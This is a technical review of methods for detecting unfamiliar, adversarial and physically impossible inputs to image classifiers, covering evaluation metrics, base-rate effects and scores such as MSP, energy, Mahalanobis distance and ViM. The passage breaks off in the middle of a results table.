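# Detecting adversarial and physically implausible inputs to learned vision systems

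## How a vision system can refuse an input

A learned vision system is a program that interprets images using rules derived from examples. Engineers collect images labeled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. Hospitals use these systems to sort scans, carmakers to read road scenes, and factories to inspect parts. The simplest kind is the image classifier, which assigns each image to one class from a fixed list.

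A classifier returns an answer for every image, even one its training did not prepare it to interpret. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model trained to recognise certain skin lesions. In a clinic, the model may receive a photograph of another skin condition or of healthy skin, and it will still output the name of a lesion. Other images mislead a classifier because an attacker has altered them or because they show something that light, geometry or the camera could not have produced.

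In all these cases, engineers can add a second component that decides whether to accept the input. If it rejects the input, the system can withhold its answer, pass the image to a person, or switch to a more cautious action.

### Why a classifier always answers

The last step in most classifiers is a function called softmax. For an image x, the network first computes one number per class, o₁ to o_K, where a larger number means a better match. Softmax then turns these numbers into probabilities:

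p(class j | x) = exp(o_j) / [exp(o₁) + … + exp(o_K)]

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) describes the premise behind this as the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes. There is no output for "none of these", so the classifier divides the full probability among the known classes even when the image shows something else.

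Softmax also discards information that might reveal the problem, because it depends only on the differences between the class numbers, not on their size. For example, if a classifier for cats, dogs and horses computes 12, 8 and 7 for a photograph of a cat, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 97.6%. A photograph of a teapot might match all three classes badly and produce −8, −12 and −13. The differences are the same, so softmax again gives "cat" a probability of 97.6%.

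Measurements on real networks show the same effect. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits and then tested it on other inputs. Its top probability averaged 91% on random noise and 92% on printed letters, both higher than the 86% it averaged on digits it got wrong. They attribute these high probabilities to the exponential function, which grows so fast that it turns small differences between the class numbers into large differences between the probabilities.

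Much of the research leaves the classifier as it is and adds a separate test, because retraining the classifier with an extra class for everything else is difficult. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, argue that the possible examples of such a class are unlimited, so retraining takes a lot of computation and is ultimately intractable. They add that a network might have to be far larger to both classify known inputs and reject the rest well.

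### Score, threshold and error rates

A detector is a rule that computes a score for an input and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for such rules, write it as

flag x if S(x) ≥ λ, otherwise accept x

where S is the score and λ the threshold. Some papers turn the score round, so that a high value means a familiar input and the system accepts whatever lies above the threshold. Nothing of substance depends on the direction.

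Many of the inputs that a detector should flag are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data. Inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution. A detector can make two errors. It can flag a trustworthy input, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag an untrustworthy one, OOD or not, which is a miss. The false alarm rate is the share of trustworthy inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of untrustworthy inputs that it flags.

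Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose five trustworthy images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and four untrustworthy ones score 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.45 catches three of the four untrustworthy images and flags one of the five trustworthy ones, for a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 catches all four untrustworthy images but doubles the false alarm rate to 40%. Raising it to 0.65 eliminates false alarms, but half of the untrustworthy images are accepted.

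Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random untrustworthy input scores as more suspect than a random trustworthy one. In the example, the untrustworthy image has the higher score in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 85%. A perfect detector would reach 100%, and random guessing would give 50%.

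A system in use has to run at one threshold, however, and a good AUROC does not guarantee good performance there. Another common measure, FPR95, uses the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs the system still accepts at that threshold, so lower is better.

AUROC and the acceptance rate at a fixed threshold can give very different impressions of the same detector. Liang and colleagues tested a simple detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Against images cropped from another photograph collection, its AUROC was 95.3%, but it accepted 34.7% of those images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs. On a different network, trained on a similar set with 100 classes, the detector did much worse against random noise. Its AUROC was 84.3%, but at the 95% threshold it accepted 99.2% of the noise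 images, which means it flagged noise less often than the 5% rate at which it flagged ordinary photographs.

Published thresholds can also make a detector look better than it is. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that benchmark studies often set a new threshold for each collection of OOD images, whereas a deployed system needs a single threshold, chosen before anyone knows what inputs it will receive. They call selecting that threshold a safety-critical design choice.

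### A warning about FPR95

FPR stands for "false positive rate". The definition above treats in-distribution inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector wrongly accepts. This is a missed detection, although the name is easily mistaken for the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate at this threshold is 5% for every detector, because the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

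Even specialists confuse missed OOD inputs with false alarms. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) correctly defines the measure as the proportion of OOD inputs that pass as in-distribution, but then describes it as indicating how prone the model is to false alarms.

Other papers use the same name for a different quantity. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats anomalous inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalies. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another and switch between the two versions without saying so. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), took in-distribution inputs as positive, but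 version 1.5 took OOD inputs as positive. Papers from 2026 still use both definitions.

The choice of positive class can change FPR95 a lot. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated a detector with an AUROC of about 85%. When its threshold caught 95% of the OOD inputs, it flagged 46% of the good ones. When its threshold accepted 95% of the good inputs, it missed 80% of the OOD ones. Either figure might appear in a results table as "FPR95". Readers comparing two papers have to check which class each counts as positive, and some papers do not state it. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted.

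### Altered images and the people who alter them

Unfamiliar images usually reach a vision system by accident, but an adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. The alteration is typically slight, and a person would give the same answer for the altered image as for the original.

Studies of such attacks need a limit on how much the attacker may change, since an attacker with no limit could simply substitute another picture. This limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. It is the largest change, in a stated distance, that the attacker is assumed to make. Two distances are common. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes to the individual pixel values, then

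- the L2 distance is √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images;
- the L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest single change, whatever happens to the other values.

The L∞ and L2 distances can rank attacks differently. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who shifts every value by 8 levels produces a faint change across the whole picture, with an L∞ distance of 8 and an L2 distance of about 3,100. An attacker who instead shifts every value in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 128 levels produces an easily visible change, with an L∞ distance of 128 but an L2 distance of only about 2,200. A claim that a detector works "up to ε" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which distance ε measures.

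We also need to settle whether the attacker is unaware of the detector, can only query it, or knows how it works.

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes an unaware attacker who has the classifier's parameters and can calculate which changes will mislead it. This attacker knows nothing about the detector and so makes no effort to avoid it.

A query-only attacker cannot see the model's parameters but can submit any image and observe the label or list of probabilities that the model returns. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares the model in this setting to an oracle in cryptography. If the system also reveals when it has refused an image, the attacker can use the refusals to learn the threshold for refusal.

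An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool both it and the model. The strongest adaptive attacker has the parameters of both. In intermediate cases, the attacker may know which detection scheme is in use but not its parameters or training data.

Papers do not always state which of these attackers they tested against. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, reviewed attacks on image classifiers and concluded that researchers had neglected to formalise the attacker's knowledge, which made results hard to compare. Readers can learn little from a detection rate for adversarial examples unless the paper also reports the budget, the distance and the attacker's knowledge.

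### Why most flags may be wrong

None of the measures so far depends on how common untrustworthy inputs are. The detection rate is measured only on untrustworthy inputs, the false alarm rate only on trustworthy ones, and the AUROC compares one of each. An operator who receives a flag, however, wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which depends heavily on how rare untrustworthy inputs are.

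Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is untrustworthy, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Among a million inputs, 100 are untrustworthy, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 trustworthy inputs, so only about 0.2% of its 50,090 flags are correct.

For a share π of untrustworthy inputs, a detection rate D and a false alarm rate F, the general formula is

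share of flags that are correct = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector raises about 5,400 false alarms an hour, or three every two seconds, and about ten correct ones. A system can reduce the number of alarms by combining frames and calibrating its threshold, but for even half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to just under 0.01%. Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught every untrustworthy input, only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct.

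Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of looking at a test's accuracy and forgetting how rare the thing it tests for is. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, however, favors accepting more false alarms and having analysts sift the results, on the grounds that a missed attack is worse. That is reasonable when there are few enough alerts to read, but not when there are three every two seconds.

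The best choice of detector can depend on how rare AI-generated images are. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector with an ensemble and calculated how both would perform if 1% of images were AI-generated. About 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

A test set with too many bad inputs hides how often a detector's flags would be wrong when bad inputs are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which concerns software agents rather than images, tested its detectors on a collection in which 87% of the runs were failures, and at least 97% of the flags were correct. For one detector with a false alarm rate of 10%, the expected share of correct flags falls to 6% if only one run in a hundred fails.

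Measurements on surveillance video are less encouraging than the worked example. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, fitted simple detectors to footage of normal activity and set each threshold to catch 90% of the abnormal frames. On new footage from the same scenes, at 10 frames a second, the detectors raised a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour, or about seven a second. On scenes they had not been fitted to, their average AUROC was 49.9%, which is chance. Rashidi deliberately chose simple detectors, and better ones may well raise fewer false alarms, but at 10 frames a second even a false alarm rate of 1% would mean 360 an hour from each camera.

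## Unfamiliar, manipulated, impossible and misread inputs

The error rates in the previous section treat all untrustworthy inputs alike, but there are four different reasons to distrust an input:

- An unfamiliar input is an OOD input, one unlike the training data.
- A manipulated input is one that somebody has changed in order to deceive, either in the image file or in the scene before the camera. This covers adversarial examples, and also doctored photographs meant to deceive people.
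- An impossible input conflicts with the laws of light, geometry, motion or sensing, either in itself or in the way the system interprets it.
- A misread input is one for which the model gives a wrong answer.

Identifying each kind of input requires different knowledge. One has to know the training data to tell that an input is unfamiliar, the input's history to tell that it was manipulated, physics and the camera to tell that it is impossible, and the right answer to tell that the system misread it.

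### Where unfamiliarity begins

Unfamiliarity is the hardest of the four to define. Researchers distinguish semantic shift, where an image shows something outside the training classes, from covariate shift, where the classes are the same but look different, for example because of fog or a new camera. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, notes that most work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection concerns semantic shift. It also offers a second definition, under which OOD inputs are those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", so unfamiliarity depends partly on what the model gets wrong.

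Covariate shift comes in degrees. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original photographs to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. These figures don't show at what point the photographs became OOD.

Adversarial examples are also hard to classify as in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin and colleagues list them among the kinds of OOD input that researchers test on. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) instead list them as a source of errors on in-distribution inputs, although the two papers share three authors.

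### Seven cases

The table applies the definitions to seven inputs. A "reading" is the system's interpretation of an input, such as "a person is standing on the road ahead".

| Input | Unfamiliar? | Manipulated? | Conflict with physics? | Misread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first kangaroo on the road | Yes | No | None in the image; possibly in the reading | Depends on the task |
| An imperceptible digital perturbation | Disputed | Yes, in the file | Usually none | If the attack works |
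| A printed sticker on a stop sign | Perhaps slightly | Yes, in the scene | None | If the attack works |
| A pedestrian projected onto the road | Probably | Yes, in the scene | In the reading | If the system reports a person |
| A cyclist painted on a van | Probably | No | In the reading | If the system reports a cyclist |
| A composite photograph with a wrong shadow | Not necessarily | Yes, in the file | In the image | Not necessarily |
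| An ordinary cat taken for a dog | No | No | None | Yes |

None of the four grounds implies another. The kangaroo is unfamiliar to a system trained on European roads, but nobody has tampered with it and it breaks no law of physics. A classifier without a kangaroo class must mislabel it, but a system that only reports obstacles may handle it well. The sticker is a manipulation, but it is a real object on a real sign, and the model may still recognise the sign.

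The composite photograph is impossible, since no arrangement of its objects under one light would cast those shadows. The objects may still all be familiar, and a classifier may name them all correctly. An impossible image can also arise without manipulation, for example if a faulty camera joins the top half of one frame to the bottom half of the next. The classifier misreads the cat, but a detector has no other reason to suspect that image.

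A car has to avoid mistaking pictures for real objects whether or not someone is trying to deceive it, although intent matters to an investigator. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* describes image-recognition software that mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real ones. Cognata, which builds driving simulators, had identified the problem. Whoever decorated the van presumably was not trying to mislead a car. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), researchers deliberately presented such pictures, including a projected pedestrian, to commercial driver-assistance systems. The systems braked, steered towards oncoming traffic and reported road signs that did not exist in response to these "phantoms".

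### Impossible images and impossible readings

Some images are impossible in themselves, while others are possible and only the system's reading of them is not. Let x be everything the sensors recorded, and let R be the process that turns a scene into a recording. Then

- the image is impossible if no scene s gives R(s) = x;
- the reading is impossible if some scenes do give R(s) = x, but the reading is true of none of them.

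The composite photograph fails the first test, but the projected pedestrian passes it because a projector has thrown real light onto a real road and the camera has recorded it faithfully. The reading "a person is standing there" fails, because a person would rise above the road surface and block the view of whatever is behind. A physical consistency check that examines only the image will therefore accept the projection, so the check has to test the reading as well.

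Whether an interpretation is impossible also depends on what the sensors recorded. A single camera frame may fit both a projected image of a pedestrian and a real one. LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, can rule out a real pedestrian if the pulses return from flat road where the body should be. The camera image can also contain clues. *Phantom of the ADAS* proposes a model that examines a detected object's context, surface and reflected light, and reports an AUROC of 99% for telling phantoms from real objects.

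An impossible reading does not require an attacker. SiliconANGLE's *Volvo’s self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia’s kangaroo* (2017) reported that Volvo's animal detection system coped with deer and caribou but not with kangaroos, which looked further away in mid-hop and closer when they landed. The system used the ground as its reference for distance, as CGTN's *Volvo's self-driving car "confused" by hopping kangaroos* explains. Simple geometry shows how large the error can be. If a system assumes that an animal's feet are on the ground, then

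apparent distance = D × h / (h − z)

where D is the true distance, h the height of the camera and z the height of the feet. With a camera 1.4 metres up, a kangaroo 20 metres away whose feet are half a metre off the ground appears to be 31 metres away. It takes about a third of a second to rise that far, so it seems to retreat at roughly 125 km/h, which no kangaroo can do. Each frame is an ordinary picture of a kangaroo, and only the sequence of distances is impossible.

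The main attraction of testing readings against physics is that the system can tell an impossible reading is wrong without knowing the right answer. This works only if the stated laws and assumptions apply to the scene, and an assumption such as feet touching the ground can easily fail.

Many wrong readings are physically possible, so physical checks cannot catch them. The label "dog" implies almost nothing about light, distance or motion, so these checks can rarely rule it out. Much more can be checked when a driving system reports an object's position, size and speed.

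### The case for detecting errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor, meaning a detector that watches a model in use and discards unsafe outputs, should aim directly at the model's errors. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the right answer. A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others, which they call out-of-model-scope inputs. The set belongs to one particular model, so replacing the model changes what the monitor should reject. The OOD label, by contrast, depends only on the task and the training data.

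They argue that OOD detection is an imperfect stand-in for error detection because it rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model would have read correctly, which makes the system less available, and accepts familiar inputs that the model misreads, which makes the system less safe.

To measure the effect, they simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true labels "in" and "out" for 27 collections of OOD images, each with two networks. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. The median was even lower for covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. All the errors it missed were on in-distribution images.

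Even 93% would be too high for a system that rarely encounters new classes. If a classifier misreads 6.3% of familiar images, as theirs did on CIFAR-10, and 1 input in 100 shows a new class, then among 10,000 inputs it misreads about 624 familiar images and all 100 new ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100 new ones, or 14% of the errors.

The choice of target also affects which monitor ranks highest and how to build one. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the ranking by OOD detection differed from the ranking by error detection. Their network misread 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 learns to treat those 127 as safe. Leaving out misread images when fitting the monitor raised the average share of errors that one simple monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

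Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose rejecting whatever the deployed model cannot predict correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detection algorithms, and none could reject a large share of images from new classes without also rejecting many altered photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor to predict when an object detector has missed a person. At a 5% false positive rate, the monitor raised the share of people found in the accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5% and outperformed the OOD methods they compared it with.

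### Errors nobody can label in advance

Guérin and colleagues say that error detection is easy to evaluate, because researchers have labelled images and can see where the model goes wrong. This holds only for the kinds of images they have already collected. Until a kangaroo first appears, for example, researchers have no image of one to label and no record of how the model responds to it. A monitor's measured success at catching errors therefore applies to the kinds of input in the test set and may not carry over to others.

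Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs without assumptions about what has changed, even with complete knowledge of the labelled training distribution and the new unlabelled inputs.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that 1,000 training photographs consist of 500 taken indoors, with 450 cats and 50 dogs, and 500 taken outdoors, with 150 cats and 350 dogs. A crude classifier labels every indoor animal a cat and every outdoor animal a dog, and is wrong 20% of the time. It then receives 1,000 unlabelled photographs from a new town, of which only 250 were taken indoors. There are two possible explanations:

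- The mix of places has changed, but each place has the same proportions of cats and dogs as before. The classifier is then wrong on 25 indoor dogs and 225 outdoor cats, or 25% of the photographs.
- The mix of animals has changed, but cats and dogs each spend as much time indoors as before. There are then 200 cats and 800 dogs, and the classifier is wrong on 50 outdoor cats and 100 indoor dogs, or 15%.

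The unlabelled photographs fit both explanations equally well. The proof concerns accuracy over a whole collection, but the same limit applies to a monitor meant to pick out every error, because counting the errors would give the accuracy.

Error prediction can still be useful. Garg and colleagues also present a method that estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence, and in their experiments it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. They acknowledge that it must fail for some kinds of change.

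Collecting real failures helps. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots, learns from both successful and failed runs, so it need not treat every unfamiliar task as a failure. But recording failures requires letting the robot fail, which is acceptable when it might drop a cup but not when it might hit a pedestrian.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) takes the opposite position to Guérin's, arguing that a method meant to find OOD inputs should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier's signals are poorly suited to this because good classifiers are designed to give the same answer when only the appearance changes.

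Dario and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The image monitor flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edge detail. The error monitor flagged cases where the network's internal values were unlike those behind its correct answers. The network misread 20.2% of ordinary test images. Each monitor caught errors on about 4% of all the images, but the image monitor needlessly rejected another 15.0%, compared with 6.6% for the error monitor.

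Heavy noise reversed the result. The network misread 81.6% of the images, and the error monitor caught misreadings on only 4.7% of all images. The image monitor caught every misreading, but only because it rejected every image. Even with the lightest noise, it rejected 99.8% of images, although the network read 68% of them correctly.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other and recommend using them in sequence. They added a third monitor, which checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. On the ordinary images, the three together caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected many images that the network had read correctly, amounting to 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this too many for a safety-critical system.

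## Scores that mark unfamiliar inputs

Most scores for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are "post-hoc", meaning engineers can add them to an already trained classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of how training affects these scores, notes that post-hoc scores also need no OOD examples and don't change the classifier's accuracy.

A classifier first turns an image x into a list of features, φ(x), often about a thousand numbers that summarise the image's content. Its last layer then combines the features into one number per class, the logits o₁ to o_K. Some scores use the features, some use the logits, and some use both. Scores for vision-language models instead compare the image with written labels. In the formulas below, a higher score S(x) means a more suspect input.

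### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 and which *SABRE* (2026), a method for choosing among detectors, describes as still the most cited. It treats an image as suspect when the classifier's top probability is low:

S_MSP(x) = 1 − max_j p(class j | x)

A classifier's top softmax probability can help mark unfamiliar images because the classifier tends to spread its probability more widely on them, though it is sometimes confident about them. Liang and colleagues refined this score by dividing the logits by a constant before applying softmax and by slightly adjusting the pixels to raise the top probability. Both steps tend to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images.

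In 2020, Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score, which replaces the top probability with the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by:

S_energy(x) = −log[exp(o₁) + … + exp(o_K)]

The name comes from statistical physics, where low-energy states are the likely ones. Two sets of logits show the difference from MSP:

| Logits | Top softmax probability | Log-sum-exp | Energy score |
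|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 5.02 | −5.02 |
| 10, 6, 5 | 0.976 | 10.02 | −10.02 |

The differences between the logits are the same in both rows, so softmax gives both images the same probabilities. The log-sum-exp rises by 5 when every logit rises by 5, so the energy score can flag the image with logits (5, 1, 0) and accept the other.

A little algebra shows what the energy score measures:

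log-sum-exp = largest logit − log(top probability)

When the classifier is confident, the last term is close to zero and the score is almost exactly the negative of the largest logit. When the classifier is unsure, the last term makes the image look more familiar. An image with logits (5, 5, 5) has a top probability of only 33%, but its log-sum-exp is 6.10, so the energy score rates it as more familiar than the image with logits (5, 1, 0). A related score, MaxLogit, avoids this by using the largest logit alone. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) notes that MaxLogit and MSP often perform similarly on small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, but MaxLogit can be much better when there are many classes.

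The extra information in the energy score does not always help. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 classifiers for ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, against five collections of OOD images. The average FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted, was 52.7% for MSP, 53.0% for energy and 49.0% for MaxLogit. Energy did far better than MSP on one vision transformer (30.7% against 44.6%) and far worse on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B (90.9% against 61.4%). One likely reason is that standard training, like MSP, depends only on the differences between logits, so it does not force familiar images to have higher logits overall.

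### Distances between features

Another approach is to check whether an image's features lie close to those of the training images. Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2018, using the Mahalanobis distance. It requires the average feature list μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features usually vary around those averages, in every direction. The score is the distance to the nearest class average:

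S_Maha(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that differs from the class average by 2 in the first feature scores (2/2)² = 1, while the same difference in the second gives (2/0.5)² = 16.

The score assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that these clouds all have the same shape. Müller and Hein show that both assumptions fail for many networks. If the clouds were Gaussian, with around a thousand features, all images of a class would have feature vectors of nearly the same length (the square root of the sum of the squared features). In the vision transformer SwinV2-B, the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors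 got low scores whether or not they were familiar.

Multiplying the features of the OOD images by a constant confirmed that feature length was responsible. The detector caught every OOD image when the features were doubled and accepted every one when they were halved. It also accepted images whose features were all set to zero. This helps explain why the Mahalanobis score can miss plain black or single-colour images, which tend to produce small features.

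Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the score. On NINCO, a collection that researchers checked by hand to exclude ImageNet classes, this cut the FPR95 for SwinV2-B from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across all 44 classifiers and five collections, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and only three classifiers did worse. Two of those three came from a training recipe that already produces feature vectors of similar length.

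The nearest-neighbour score, which Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It also divides each feature list by its length, giving z(x), and then measures the distance to the k-th closest training image:

S_KNN(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

Using the k-th neighbour instead of the closest prevents one odd training image from making everything near it look familiar. The nearest-neighbour score needs a lot of memory, however. With a million training images and 1,024 features, the detector has to store about a billion numbers, compared with about two million for the class averages and covariance matrix. In Müller and Hein's tests, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, much worse than the corrected Mahalanobis score.

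### Virtual-logit matching

Virtual-logit matching (ViM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines features and logits. The features of training images vary mostly along a limited set of directions. ViM measures the part of an image's features that lies outside those directions, called the residual, and turns its length r(x) into the logit of an invented "none of these" class:

o₀ = α × r(x)

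S_ViM(x) = exp(o₀) / [exp(o₀) + exp(o₁) + … + exp(o_K)]

The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual, which puts the invented class's logit on the same scale as those of the real classes. The score is the softmax probability of the invented class.

The image with logits (10, 6, 5) would easily pass as familiar under both MSP and energy. ViM gives the invented class a probability of 0.7% if the image's virtual logit is 5, but 73% if its features lie far outside the usual directions and the virtual logit is 11. ViM ranks images in the same order as o₀ minus the log-sum-exp, so it amounts to the energy score plus evidence from the features. Its average FPR95 over the 44 classifiers was 41.9%, the best of any method not based on the Mahalanobis distance.

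### Comparing an image with words

Vision-language models can classify images without training on a fixed list of classes. The best known, CLIP, learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's feature vector I(x) with the vectors T_j of phrases such as "a photo of a cat", using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

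In this setting, "OOD" usually means that the image shows something not on the user's list of names. A teapot counts as OOD if the names are "cat", "dog" and "horse", even though CLIP's training data may well include pictures of teapots.

Maximum concept matching (MCM), from 2022, applies the MSP idea to these similarities. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, give the formula for the top probability, which here becomes

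S_MCM(x) = 1 − max_j exp(cos(I(x), T_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(I(x), T_k)/τ)

where the temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. MCM has the same weakness as MSP. At τ = 0.01, cosines of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.25 give a top probability of 97.6%, and so do cosines of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.15.

Negative labels address this by giving the model names for things outside the list. The NegLabel method, from 2024, uses the share of the total similarity that goes to the negative labels:

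S_neg(x) = B / (A + B)

where A is the sum of exp(cos/τ) over the known class names and B is the same sum over the negative labels. Suppose a photograph of a teapot has cosines of 0.25 with "cat", 0.21 with "dog" and 0.20 with "horse". MCM gives "cat" 97.6% and accepts the image. If "teapot" is a negative label and has a cosine of 0.29, it takes 98.2% of the total, and the detector flags the image.

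The method depends on the choice of words. NegLabel takes words from WordNet, a large lexical database, and keeps those least similar to the known class names. These words work well for detecting very different objects, such as teapots, but are unlikely to include a close relative of a known class, such as another breed of dog.

Others have tried to describe what a class lacks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask a language model what distinguishes, say, a tiger from similar animals, and turn the answer into phrases such as "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur". CLIP's text features may not represent the word "no" properly, so they train additional parameters to pull each phrase towards images of the right class and away from the others. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes,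 they report AUROCs 1.1 to 4.4 points higher than the best earlier method on four OOD datasets.

### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure changes the classifier instead of the score. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed it in 2018. During training, the classifier receives ordinary labelled images and also a collection of outliers, and it learns to give the outliers no clear answer. The training procedure minimises

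average of −log p(correct class | x) over the labelled images
+ λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_j log p(class j | x) over the outliers

where λ sets how much the outliers matter. The outlier term is smallest when all K classes get the same probability. With three classes, it is 1.10 for an even split but 3.02 for an outlier with logits (5, 1, 0), so training pushes the classifier away from confident answers on outliers. MSP can then separate them from familiar images more easily.

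Weitang Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to the energy score. Their training procedure penalises familiar images whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low. This directly controls the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training leaves unconstrained.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure also helped classifiers detect kinds of outlier they had not trained on. The method requires retraining the classifier and a collection of outliers that contains none of the known classes, which is hard to assemble when there are 1,000 classes. Tests can also overstate the method's performance if the test outliers resemble those used in training. Some researchers generate artificial outliers instead of collecting real ones. A method called EOE applies a similar idea to vision-language models without any training. It uses a language model to generate categories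 that might be confused with the known ones and treats those as negative labels.

### Results with large pretrained models

Most recent studies start from large models that have learned general features from huge image collections. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP with DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions. The table gives some of the paper's results with ImageNet-1K as the known classes, averaged over OOD images from four collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures.

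| Score | Backbone | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 82.0% | 59.9% |
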